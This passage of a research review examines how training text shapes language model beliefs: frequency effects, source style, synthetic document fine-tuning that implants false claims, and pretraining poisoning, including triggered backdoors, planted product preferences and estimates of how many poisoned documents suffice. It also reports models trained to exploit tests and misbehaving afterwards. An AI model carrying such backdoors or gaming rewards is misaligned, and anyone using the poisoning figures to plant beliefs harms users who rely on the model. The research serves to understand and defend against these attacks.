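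How a side's probability is split among different answers still affects what readers see, because greedy decoding also favours answers that don't share their probability with near-alternatives. Under greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with consistent errors. If this carries over to disputes about the world, a thousand articles repeating one false version of an event would do more damage than a thousand articles that each got it wrong differently. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, and algebra problems are very different from political disputes, but the arithmetic behind the splitting effect doesn't depend on the subject.

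### An exception, and the role of predictability

Consistency doesn't guarantee that a false account gets its full share of the probability. One consistent false rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution got 55.6% of the probability against this rule at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Completion lengths matched and each problem had only one false string, so neither length nor the splitting of probability among several false strings explains the gap. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for it.

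More complicated rules did no worse than simple ones. When Krestnikov made the added amount depend on a table of 4, 16 or 64 entries, the correct solution's share at 86 million parameters was 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. If models discounted an account for being hard to describe, that share should have risen as the table grew.

The correct answer's share of the probability did change with how easily the model could predict the error. Krestnikov tested models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, varying how the corpus selected the error it used and scoring the correct answer against the same kind of error set each time. The correct answer's share was 54.5–56.8% when the error was selected at random, but only 43.1–44.7% when one visible digit in the problem determined it. The second result is hard to interpret because, in the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer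 still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the error that the corpus used. The low overall share may mean that the model had become less sure of its arithmetic, without moving towards the false system.

Frequency outweighed all of this when the errors were consistent. The smallest model assigned the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the corpus, and in 90% when they made up 80%. Correct answers fared better when the errors varied. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, compared with its 20% share of the corpus.

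### Overwriting an answer the model already has

Krestnikov's models were trained on both accounts from the start. Churina and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of already pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on true and false statements of 52 items, varying the share that were false.

| False share of the statements | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
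| 0.1 | 5–9% |
| 0.5 | 27–33% |
| 0.9 and 1.0 | over 55%, peaking at about 64% in the 7-billion-parameter model |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 0.5 upwards, but the detailed results support that figure only from 0.9.

These rates are well below the baseline, but they are calculated over all answers, including the roughly a quarter to a third that matched neither the true version nor the false one. Among the remaining answers, about 7–14% were false at a false share of 0.1, and about 36–51% at 0.5. These are rough estimates from published ranges, but they are close to what frequency matching predicts for the new text alone.

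That is surprising, because a Qwen model's pretraining data must already have mentioned the capital of France an enormous number of times. If every exposure had counted equally, the added statements would hardly have changed the overall topic share. Later exposures evidently counted far more than earlier ones.

The design of the experiment probably explains much of this. The model trained only on the tested items, for 12,000 steps of four short passages each, or roughly 900 passages per item. There was no ordinary text to space out the exposures or repeat the older facts. A developer who updates a model on new web pages would mix the same passages into far more other text, and the results don't show how much of the effect would remain.

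The training also sharply lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, at every share of false statements tested. Continued pretraining on true statements alone caused a much smaller drop. Late in training, models that had to justify a false answer often repeated themselves in loops or produced fragments.

A model would give the same answer to a question over many checkpoints and then switch within a short stretch of training. With entirely false text, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. Some of this suddenness comes from the scoring. The gap between the two answers' log-probabilities can shrink steadily, but the preferred answer changes only when the gap crosses zero.

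Measurements inside the 3-billion-parameter model suggest a more gradual change. Churina and colleagues compared the scores of the first tokens of the true and false answers, averaged over the 52 questions. When a tenth of the statements were false, the true answer led by 3 to 4 points in the late layers. At the last layer, it trailed by about 1.5 points when half were false, by 4.5 when nine-tenths were false and by 7.3 when all were false.

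The share of answers that matched neither version stayed fairly stable as the false share rose, so contradictory text did not make the models noticeably vaguer. This follows from the training objective. If half the documents in a corpus state one thing and half state another, a model learns to write each statement about half the time. It learns to write that sources disagree only if some documents mention the disagreement.

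### Whether the minority account survives

An account that rarely appears in a model's answers can still be stored in the model. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued pretraining GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of them had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model on only one biography per person.

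A model of this kind processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction from each one. Through the middle layers, the entropy of these predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell steadily in both copies. From layer 40 onwards, it kept falling towards 0 in the copy without conflicts but rose towards 1 in the copy with them. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, so this rise is roughly what one would expect if both accounts were still competing. Three other models showed the same pattern.

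Pham and colleagues could also switch some of the answers by copying the activity of one late layer from the conflict-free model into the conflicted one. This worked in 21–67% of the invented cases, depending on the model. In cases built from real-world facts, the best rates were only 14–43%. Planted disagreements may be easier to locate in a model than real ones, and findings from invented biographies may not transfer well to real ones.

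A more direct approach is to ask for both accounts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (August 2026) introduced ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions to which reliable sources give different answers. They used a language model to search for contradictions among web documents that a standard quality filter had rejected. They kept a question only if independent sources supported both answers, and human reviewers checked the results. One question is about Mother Teresa's birth date, which sources give as 26 or 27 August 1910. Another is about the cause of death that Pakistani officials first announced for Benazir Bhutto, either a skull fracture or a gunshot wound.

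The 32 models answered without web access. The best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of questions and only one on 45.3%. It failed on the remaining 2.4%, either recalling neither account or adding a wrong one. The models had instructions to state every value they remembered and to mention that sources disagree. Ordinary questions don't include such instructions, so everyday answers are probably more one-sided.

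Changing the temperature from 1 to 0 altered the rate of complete answers by less than half a percentage point in each of four models. That fits the instructions, since a model listing everything it can recall doesn't have to choose one account over another.

### Exposure to each side

Pan and colleagues then counted the documents supporting each account in a public web corpus and compared the counts with the models' answers. They used the two counts as separate predictors, so each estimate holds the other count constant. The table gives the change, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of supporting documents, measured on a logarithmic scale.

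| More documents for | Both accounts given | Only one given | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more common account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The less common account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

More text on the dominant side was associated with a model having some knowledge of the matter, while more text on the minority side was associated with knowledge that a second account existed. This suggests that adding documents for a neglected account could make a model's answers more complete than adding documents on the subject in general would.

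The counts are only a proxy for each model's training data. Most developers don't disclose their data, so Pan and colleagues used one public corpus for all 32 models, though some developers may have filtered out the relevant pages or repeated others many times. The results are also correlational. A minority account with many supporting documents is more likely to appear in text that explains the disagreement, and a model could learn both answers from a single such page. The responses to the Mother Teresa question suggest this, since eighteen models gave both dates and typically explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th.

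The results by type of disagreement are consistent with this. Models gave complete answers most often, 38.9% of the time on average, when accounts differed because of how something was measured or estimated. For example, 30 of the 32 models gave both 50 million and 100 million as estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic. The average was 18.0% when sources simply reported different things. For example, no model gave both 1974 and 1976 as founding years for Grameen Bank, a Bangladeshi lender.

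Larger models failed less often, but much of the improvement came from answers that gave only one account. The failure rate was 81.4% for the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters and 8.5% for the one with 397 billion. Between the same two models, answers with only one account rose from 17.0% to 59.2%, and complete answers rose from 1.7% to 32.3%.

Reasoning before answering helped some of the strongest models, raising the rate of complete answers by 14 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It slightly lowered the rate for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models, which could omit a minority account after reasoning. Without reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model gave 5 August 1962 as the date of Marilyn Monroe's death and added that some accounts give 4 August. With reasoning, it gave only 5 August and wrote that no reputable source reports a different date.

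## How wording and source change the weight of a document

A model may not simply match the frequencies in its corpus, so a thousand forum posts may influence it more or less than a thousand encyclopedia entries. A model that predicts text well can distinguish the two, and it could use the difference when it answers a question or when it learns from new text. Researchers have found signs of both, but the effects are mostly modest, and most of the experiments added invented facts to models that had already finished pretraining.

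### Types of author

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn types of author. A broadcaster and a health agency write in a similar formal style and agree on many facts, while conspiracy sites have habits of their own. Guessing the type of author helps a model predict the next word. The model can then continue with the claims that this type tends to make, even on a subject that the particular author never covered. In simplified form, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* becomes an average over author types *k*:

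$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, p(y \mid k, x)$$

Suppose reliable authors give answer A 90% of the time and unreliable ones 20%. If the wording of a question makes it 80% likely that the author is reliable, the model gives A a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. If the wording makes it only 30% likely, the probability of A falls to 41%, although the corpus hasn't changed.

Joshi and colleagues looked for such types by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early chat model, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers to 164 other questions from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers cut it to 10%. The two sets of questions had no facts in common, so the model can't have learned the answers directly. Training on ordinary trivia or search questions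 didn't help, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the improvement.

Part of the improvement may come from the test itself. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so the harmful effect carried over to these questions better than the helpful one.

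Joshi and colleagues also trained a tiny model from scratch on equations, each beginning with the name of its author. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one corpus, two authors nearly always used the true meanings and two the false ones. In another, each author was truthful about different operators. The model learned a general signal for truthful authors much more clearly from the first corpus, because authors who were right about one operator were usually right about the rest. Real authors are less consistent than those in the first corpus, and web pages don't always name them.

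A model might also learn to recognise claims that sound true, and so favour familiar claims over accurate ones. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested this on checkpoints of OLMo 3. They gave the model labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked it to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models repeatedly switched between labelling claims by truth and by plausibility, and further pretraining did not steadily improve them.

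The sharpest swing Wen and colleagues describe came from a different test, in which the answers to the sample sums happened to run 1, 2, 3. The 32-billion-parameter model solved the next sum 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and general methods compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which the model uses. Whatever the cause, a researcher who compares a single checkpoint from before a batch of documents with a single one from after it could mistake such a swing for an effect of the documents.

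### Labels and style

The type of author may also affect how much a model learns from a new document. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this using two random strings with no prior meaning as labels. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on shortened versions of statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each beginning with one of the two strings. Separate questions and answers about the aliases always agreed with statements that carried one string and always contradicted those that carried the other.

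In a second stage, the model trained on statements about new aliases, each marked with one of the two strings, but no questions. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable string. The difference was small but held across 20 runs. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. The model had learned to predict both kinds of statement equally well, so its training loss did not show that it would use one kind more than the other.

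One result doesn't fit. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did best on statements with a third string that first appeared in the second stage. They have no explanation for this, and the effect disappeared when they merged the two stages.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested style instead. They invented 1,000 people and created two conflicting versions of each person's life, each told in five short biographies, with a different style for each version. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the mixture, then checked which version it assigned a higher probability when the facts were stated in short, simple sentences. Because both versions appeared in the same number of documents, frequency matching predicts that the model would favor each one 50% of the time.

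| Styles in conflict | Cases in which the first style's version was more probable |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

The results behind these averages vary widely by kind of fact. Newspapers beat novels on 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. The preference for newspapers persisted when Li and colleagues wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just matching their style. Against social media, newspapers won 57–61% of cases in three of the models tested and 77.3% in the fourth, Pythia-6.9B. These are percentages of wins, so they don't show how much more probable the winning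 version was.

Li and colleagues think models favour styles whose content usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they labelled the biographies with invented newspaper names, which they divided into two groups. For some people, they also added unlabelled biographies that supported one group's version. When this support was evenly split, the model preferred neither group. When it was split nine to one, the model also favoured the better-supported newspapers on other people, for whom each group had a single biography. The same method removed the preference for newspaper style over novels, and then reversed it.

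If this holds in pretraining, a model could give a source more weight on contested claims because that source agrees with others on uncontested ones. That would help any outlet that reports sport and weather accurately, even if a government scripts its political news. But neither Li nor Krasheninnikov tested source labels in full-scale pretraining, where an outlet's name may appear in many forms or not at all.

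Later work found less effect from a source's apparent credibility. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 documents that supported a false claim. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The model adopted the claim equally well each time. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's adoption of the claim on some tests, though it also made the documents more generic.

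The difference may be due to how much the documents contradicted each other. Li's biographies gave conflicting accounts in equal numbers, while Slocum's documents all agreed, so there was no competing account for a credible source to outweigh. A disputed claim in a real corpus is closer to Li's case, but with far more text on each side.

### Documents that take a claim for granted

Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, researchers describe a world in which some claim is true. A language model then writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers from that world, and the target model trains on them by ordinary next-token prediction. The documents mostly treat the claim as common knowledge, without arguing for it.

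The 24 false claims ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer rejecting a contract in 2022, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth by checking whether the model used each claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled that for known truths.

The trained models did well on most of these tests. One that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote software for an oven. The models held to most of the claims through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Even with longer reasoning, they changed sides in at most about 10% of their reasoning traces. They did less well on blatant falsehoods. For example, the model that had learned the inverse cube law used it in physics problems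 but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues searched the internal activity of a smaller model for any single direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one that worked for most claims but failed for all those about events after the model's training data ended, and for three of the five about plausible earlier events. Training instilled a false claim more easily when the model had assigned it a higher probability beforehand.

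Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. Greater variety hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased the model's use of the claim in answering indirect ones. Documents that agreed with each other and restated the claim clearly worked much better than vague ones, while realism made little difference. Fifty differently written articles could therefore affect a model's reasoning more than fifty paraphrases of one press release, even if the model answered direct questions the same way in both cases.

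After training on English documents alone, the model also gave the false version equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This is far more transfer between languages than Gaber found in small bilingual models, probably because Slocum's model was much larger and already multilingual.

All of this evidence comes from finished assistants, which limits what it shows about pretraining. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that training an assistant on synthetic documents also makes it treat unrelated fictions as real. Qwen3-14B gave a 3% chance that the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, was real before this training, and 53% afterwards. When they instead trained the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the assistant, the figure was 18%.

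On five false claims, this second method instilled slightly weaker beliefs, scoring 82 instead of 93 out of 100, but avoided 73% of the confusion about made-up names. Some of what looks like deep belief in such studies may therefore come from the model becoming generally worse at telling what is real. Slocum and colleagues reduced this risk by starting each document with a marker that the model did not learn to produce. In Nutter's tests, a similar marker cut one model's average belief in made-up names from 59% to 28%.

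Another limit appears with further training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, wrote roughly 56,000 documents on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a test to score well without doing the task. The documents presented it as a useful way for developers to find those flaws. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on them endorsed this view when asked and defended it in debate.

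Jose and Stastny then trained the model on coding problems that rewarded such exploits. Models that learn to exploit tests often start to misbehave in other ways, but telling them during this training that the exploits are acceptable prevents this. The documents failed to prevent it, with misbehaviour scores ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the instruction. In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did carry those views into the later model. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more predictably than they can replace one. A model might thus repeat a new position on a contested claim while older associations still govern how it handles related matters.

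### Warnings and denials

Labelling a document as false has surprisingly little effect on whether a model believes it. Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a line saying that the document was meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed which statements were wrong. Both warnings reduced belief in blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. The model could interpret the warnings, since it readily identified the documents as untrustworthy when asked.

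A likely reason is that next-token training makes the whole document more probable, and a one-line warning is a small part of a document about 500 tokens long. The model could have learned to make the claim only after a warning, but nothing else in the training mix taught it to answer differently when the warning was missing.

Telling the model to pretend worked better. When Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations that opened with an instruction to treat a false account as true, it no longer made the claim once the instruction was removed. Placing the same instruction at the top of documents prevented belief in the blatant falsehoods but not in all the others.

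Training can also teach a model to rely on a statement at the top of a document. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on documents that each began with a short statement of a false claim and then assumed it was true. They then put new false claims in the same position in the prompt. The original model treated these claims as its own knowledge in 9% of answers to simple questions. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after 10,000, although the model gave up these beliefs more easily when challenged than beliefs it had learned from documents dedicated to a claim. Warnings might also work if a corpus contained enough examples of what they imply, but this experiment tested only statements that the model should accept.

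Models also handle negation poorly in prompts. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. A model that overlooks "not" in a question may also learn little from it in a training document, though Yoon and colleagues didn't test that.

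None of this shows that fact checks spread the claims they rebut. Slocum's documents had a warning at the top but asserted the falsehood throughout, whereas a fact check argues against the falsehood and usually gives the correct version, which the model can also learn.

### Beliefs that the text only implies

A framing is a recurring way of describing something that favours one side, such as always calling a tax a burden. It is harder to test whether a framing can give a model a stance that no document states, because most synthetic documents state their claim somewhere. The closest experiment concerns beliefs about oneself. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus.

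Wu and colleagues trained models on sets of about 343 replies, each set written from one of six beliefs, such as being incapable or being lovable. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of replies. They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, in which each question had six possible answers, one for each belief. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how a person explains events or copes with them, the share of answers that matched the trained belief rose by 14–24 percentage points from 16.7%.

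Training changed which belief the replies expressed, as well as making their tone gloomier or more cheerful. Among replies with the same tone as the trained belief, 46–52% expressed that belief, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce the shift. When Wu and colleagues trained only on the half of the sentences from which the belief was hardest to guess, the overall effect was 4.3 points smaller but spread just as readily to other kinds of question.

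The training also changed how models behaved on unrelated tasks. Models trained on reactions from an incapable person chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the opposite belief when asked factual questions that both could answer.

Attributing the words to someone else weakened the effect without removing it. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they appeared as the thoughts of a person named Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. As with Slocum's warnings, the model still learned from text it had no reason to adopt as its own view. Contrary text weakened the effect more than attribution did. Replacing some replies with ones expressing another belief made the result less specific than replacing them with neutral ones.

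Some of the shift may not reflect a change in belief, because the trained models tended to favour the matching replies whatever the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted that general tendency in the Llama model, the shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief.

Models can sometimes infer unstated facts too. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 3 on the distances between a nameless city and known ones, then asked which city it was. The ability to answer came and went across checkpoints, so whether a model can combine scattered hints may depend on when they appear in pretraining.

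The evidence on political framing is thin. Every reply in Wu's training sets came from a single belief, while a framing in a real corpus competes with other framings and a vast amount of unrelated text. Slocum's finding that clear restatement works better than vague support suggests that models learn less from implication than from direct statement, at least for facts. A model will certainly learn that "tax" and "burden" often occur together in some kinds of writing, but these experiments don't establish whether it would then oppose a tax when asked a neutral question, or how many documents that would take.

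## How much planted text is enough to change a model

Poisoning experiments come closest to measuring how much text it takes to change a model, because the experimenter decides how much to add. One of the best-known results is that 0.1% of the pretraining tokens can be enough, and another is that about 250 documents can be enough. Most of these experiments planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger string. Ordinary text never contradicts a backdoor, but documents on a contested claim contradict each other, so the same amounts may not be enough to change a model's stance.

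### Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to poison pretraining and then check what survived post-training. Earlier researchers had poisoned models at later stages of training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, came from planted dialogues between a user and an assistant. For post-training, they fine-tuned the models on example conversations, then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

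Three of the four attacks used a trigger. The first made the model write gibberish. After post-training, the model still did so for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, and wrote normally without it. The second made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. This attack also survived post-training and worked better in larger models. Zhang and colleagues designed the third to make the model comply with harmful requests, but it had no measurable effect after ordinary safety training.

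The fourth attack had no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. It covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. In the factual comparisons, the planted text always favoured the wrong side, for example by claiming that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. Each comparison had 50 differently worded questions. Zhang and colleagues used 40 in training and held back ten for testing. For each test question, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted side or to one favouring the other side.

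After both steps of post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, on both products and facts. The paper describes this bias as consistent and plots its size on a chart, but doesn't give the numbers. In one sample answer, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and made up areas for the two states to support this.

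All 100 comparisons probably shared the 0.1% of planted text, so 0.1% is probably not the amount needed to change one belief. The paper doesn't describe the split, but it lists 105 saved models, from seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. The four attacks and three weaker versions of the gibberish attack account for all seven settings, which leaves one set of runs to cover all the beliefs. With an even split, each comparison had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. At roughly 50 tokens per dialogue, that is about 20,000 dialogues per comparison, with each of the 40 distinct dialogues appearing about 500 times.

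The paper's headline figure of 0.001% comes from the gibberish attack, the only attack Zhang and colleagues repeated with less planted text. They tried 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of tokens, and it still worked at 0.001%. They did not reduce the amount in the belief test, so that test doesn't show whether a smaller amount would have been enough. Its estimated share per comparison is also 0.001%, but this is a coincidence.

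### The same 250 documents at every model size

All of Zhang's models trained on the same number of tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens, and the experiment couldn't show whether the percentage or the count mattered. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The larger models therefore trained on much more clean text, while the number of planted documents stayed at 100, 250 or 500.

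The backdoor again produced gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by the increase in perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Their share of the corpus was tiny and fell as the models grew. Souly and colleagues give the first and last percentages in this table, and the other two come from the same calculation.

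| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Larger models learn more from each example, which might have offset the effect of the extra clean text. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual number of tokens. Even when the model stayed the same size, a fourfold difference in clean text had little effect on the attack.

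They found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. They resumed the model's pretraining from the halfway point with planted samples at rates from 0.1% to 5%. At any point in training, the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many planted samples the model had seen. The model needed more planted samples when a single training step contained many of them, perhaps because the number of separate updates also matters. Larger models may be easier targets for some backdoors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that its attack on AI agents became steadily more successful as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

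A fixed count seems to conflict with the finding by Gu and colleagues that a model learns a fact only if it appears above a certain frequency. The two results roughly agree when the corpus grows with the model. Gu's threshold frequency *f* fell with model size *M* as *M*^(−1.152), while Souly's training tokens *D* grew in proportion to *M*. The number of exposures needed, *k*, should therefore change as

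$$k \propto f \times D \propto M^{-1.152} \times M = M^{-0.152}$$

That is a drop of only about 37% from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues studied biographies, not backdoors, so this shows only that the two findings are compatible.

### Counts in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning stage. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of planted examples needed hardly changed when they increased the rest of the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that switched its answers to German. With 50 to 90 planted examples, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The planted examples made up 5–9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

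For *k* planted examples in a dataset of *n*, they fitted GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate *A* with the formula

$$A = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k = \frac{\ln\left[\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln(1/A)\right]}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The dataset's size appears inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect on *k*. For 80% success, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises *k* by about 17%. The formula gives values of 32 and 37, which are lower than the experiments needed, so it describes how slowly *k* grows better than how large *k* is. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas could fit the same data. The formula they fitted to the Pythia pretraining results didn't include the dataset's size.

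The number of planted examples needed depends on how the model is trained. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a sixteenth of its original value.

The amount of clean data mixed in with the planted text can also matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes attempts to make models reply in German to someone called Michael. After training on 100,000 planted examples alone, Qwen3-8B did this at most 4% of the time. With 2,500 planted examples among 97,500 clean ones, it did so 92% of the time, though in a single run. When there were only 500 planted examples, however, adding clean ones lowered the success rate as the average number of planted examples per training step fell below one. With 100,000 clean examples, the behaviour disappeared when the number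 of planted examples was cut from 500 to 400.

### Why a fixed count may not apply to stances

Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more planted data. They note that most backdoors in earlier work only make the model's output collapse, and name belief manipulation as one of two exceptions.

Suppose *k* planted documents continue a passage one way and *m* clean documents continue it another way. If the model matches the frequencies in its training data, it gives the planted version a probability of *k*/(*k* + *m*), which is the planted documents' share of the documents on that topic.

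No clean document contains a rare trigger, so *m* is zero and the probability is 1, however large the corpus. The attacker needs only enough documents for the model to learn the pattern. For a contested claim, *m* usually grows with the corpus. If a fraction *r* of the *N* clean documents takes the other side, the number of planted documents needed to reach a topic share of *s* is

$$k = \frac{s}{1-s}\, rN$$

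If one in every million clean documents takes the opposing side of a contested claim, an even split requires 1,000 planted documents in a corpus of 1 billion documents and 10,000 in a corpus of 10 billion, or 0.0001% in both cases. Frequency matching therefore predicts that an attacker must plant a fixed percentage of the corpus for contested claims, but a fixed number of documents for backdoors.

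This is an inference from the training objective, and real claims would fall somewhere between the two cases. If hardly anyone has written about a small company, the training data would contain almost no text opposing a false claim about it, and the claim would behave much like a trigger. The data would contain a lot of text opposing a claim about which side started a famous war.

A direct test would keep the number of planted documents fixed and vary the number of opposing documents. The topic-share experiments by Churina and colleagues don't do this, because each false statement they added replaced a true one. Several other experiments changed beliefs without a trigger, and they give some idea of how much planted text this takes.

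### Planted preferences between products

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports the closest test in pretraining. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted a preference for one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault, at three rates. Each model had one planted preference and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a given rate, larger models saw more planted tokens. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the poisoned base models preferred the planted side than clean models did, with the approximate number of planted tokens in brackets.

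| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 (26,000) | +9.5 (260,000) | +18.6 (2.6 million) |
| 150 million | +4.7 (60,000) | +16.0 (600,000) | +20.1 (6 million) |
| 260 million | +6.5 (104,000) | +15.1 (1 million) | +19.6 (10 million) |
| 709 million | +11.1 (284,000) | +17.6 (2.8 million) | +20.7 (28 million) |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 (520,000) | +18.7 (5.2 million) | +19.0 (52 million) |

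The number of planted tokens predicts a model's shift better than their percentage of the training data does. At a constant rate of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 to 11.2 points as the models and their corpora grew. About 260,000 planted tokens shifted the smallest model by 9.5 points, and 284,000 shifted the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, although the rates differed by a factor of ten. The match isn't exact, since 600,000 tokens had more effect on the 150-million-parameter model than 520,000 had on the largest one.

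This is some evidence that a fixed number of planted documents is enough even without a trigger, but it has two weaknesses. Larger models may learn more from the same amount of text, and the experiment didn't vary corpus size separately from model size. The web also probably contains few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault, so there was little text to contradict what was planted. When the amount planted was small, the main difficulty may have been learning the preference at all, which depends on the number of documents. On a subject with thousands of opposing documents, the percentage could matter more.

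The effect was also much weaker than that of a backdoor. In Souly's study, 420,000 tokens reliably made models produce gibberish. Here, 260,000 to 600,000 tokens moved preferences by 10 to 16 points, and no amount moved them by much more than 20. The planted texts averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 260,000 tokens is roughly 5,000 exposures. Post-training then removed most of the preference shift in the larger models.

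### Planted medical misinformation
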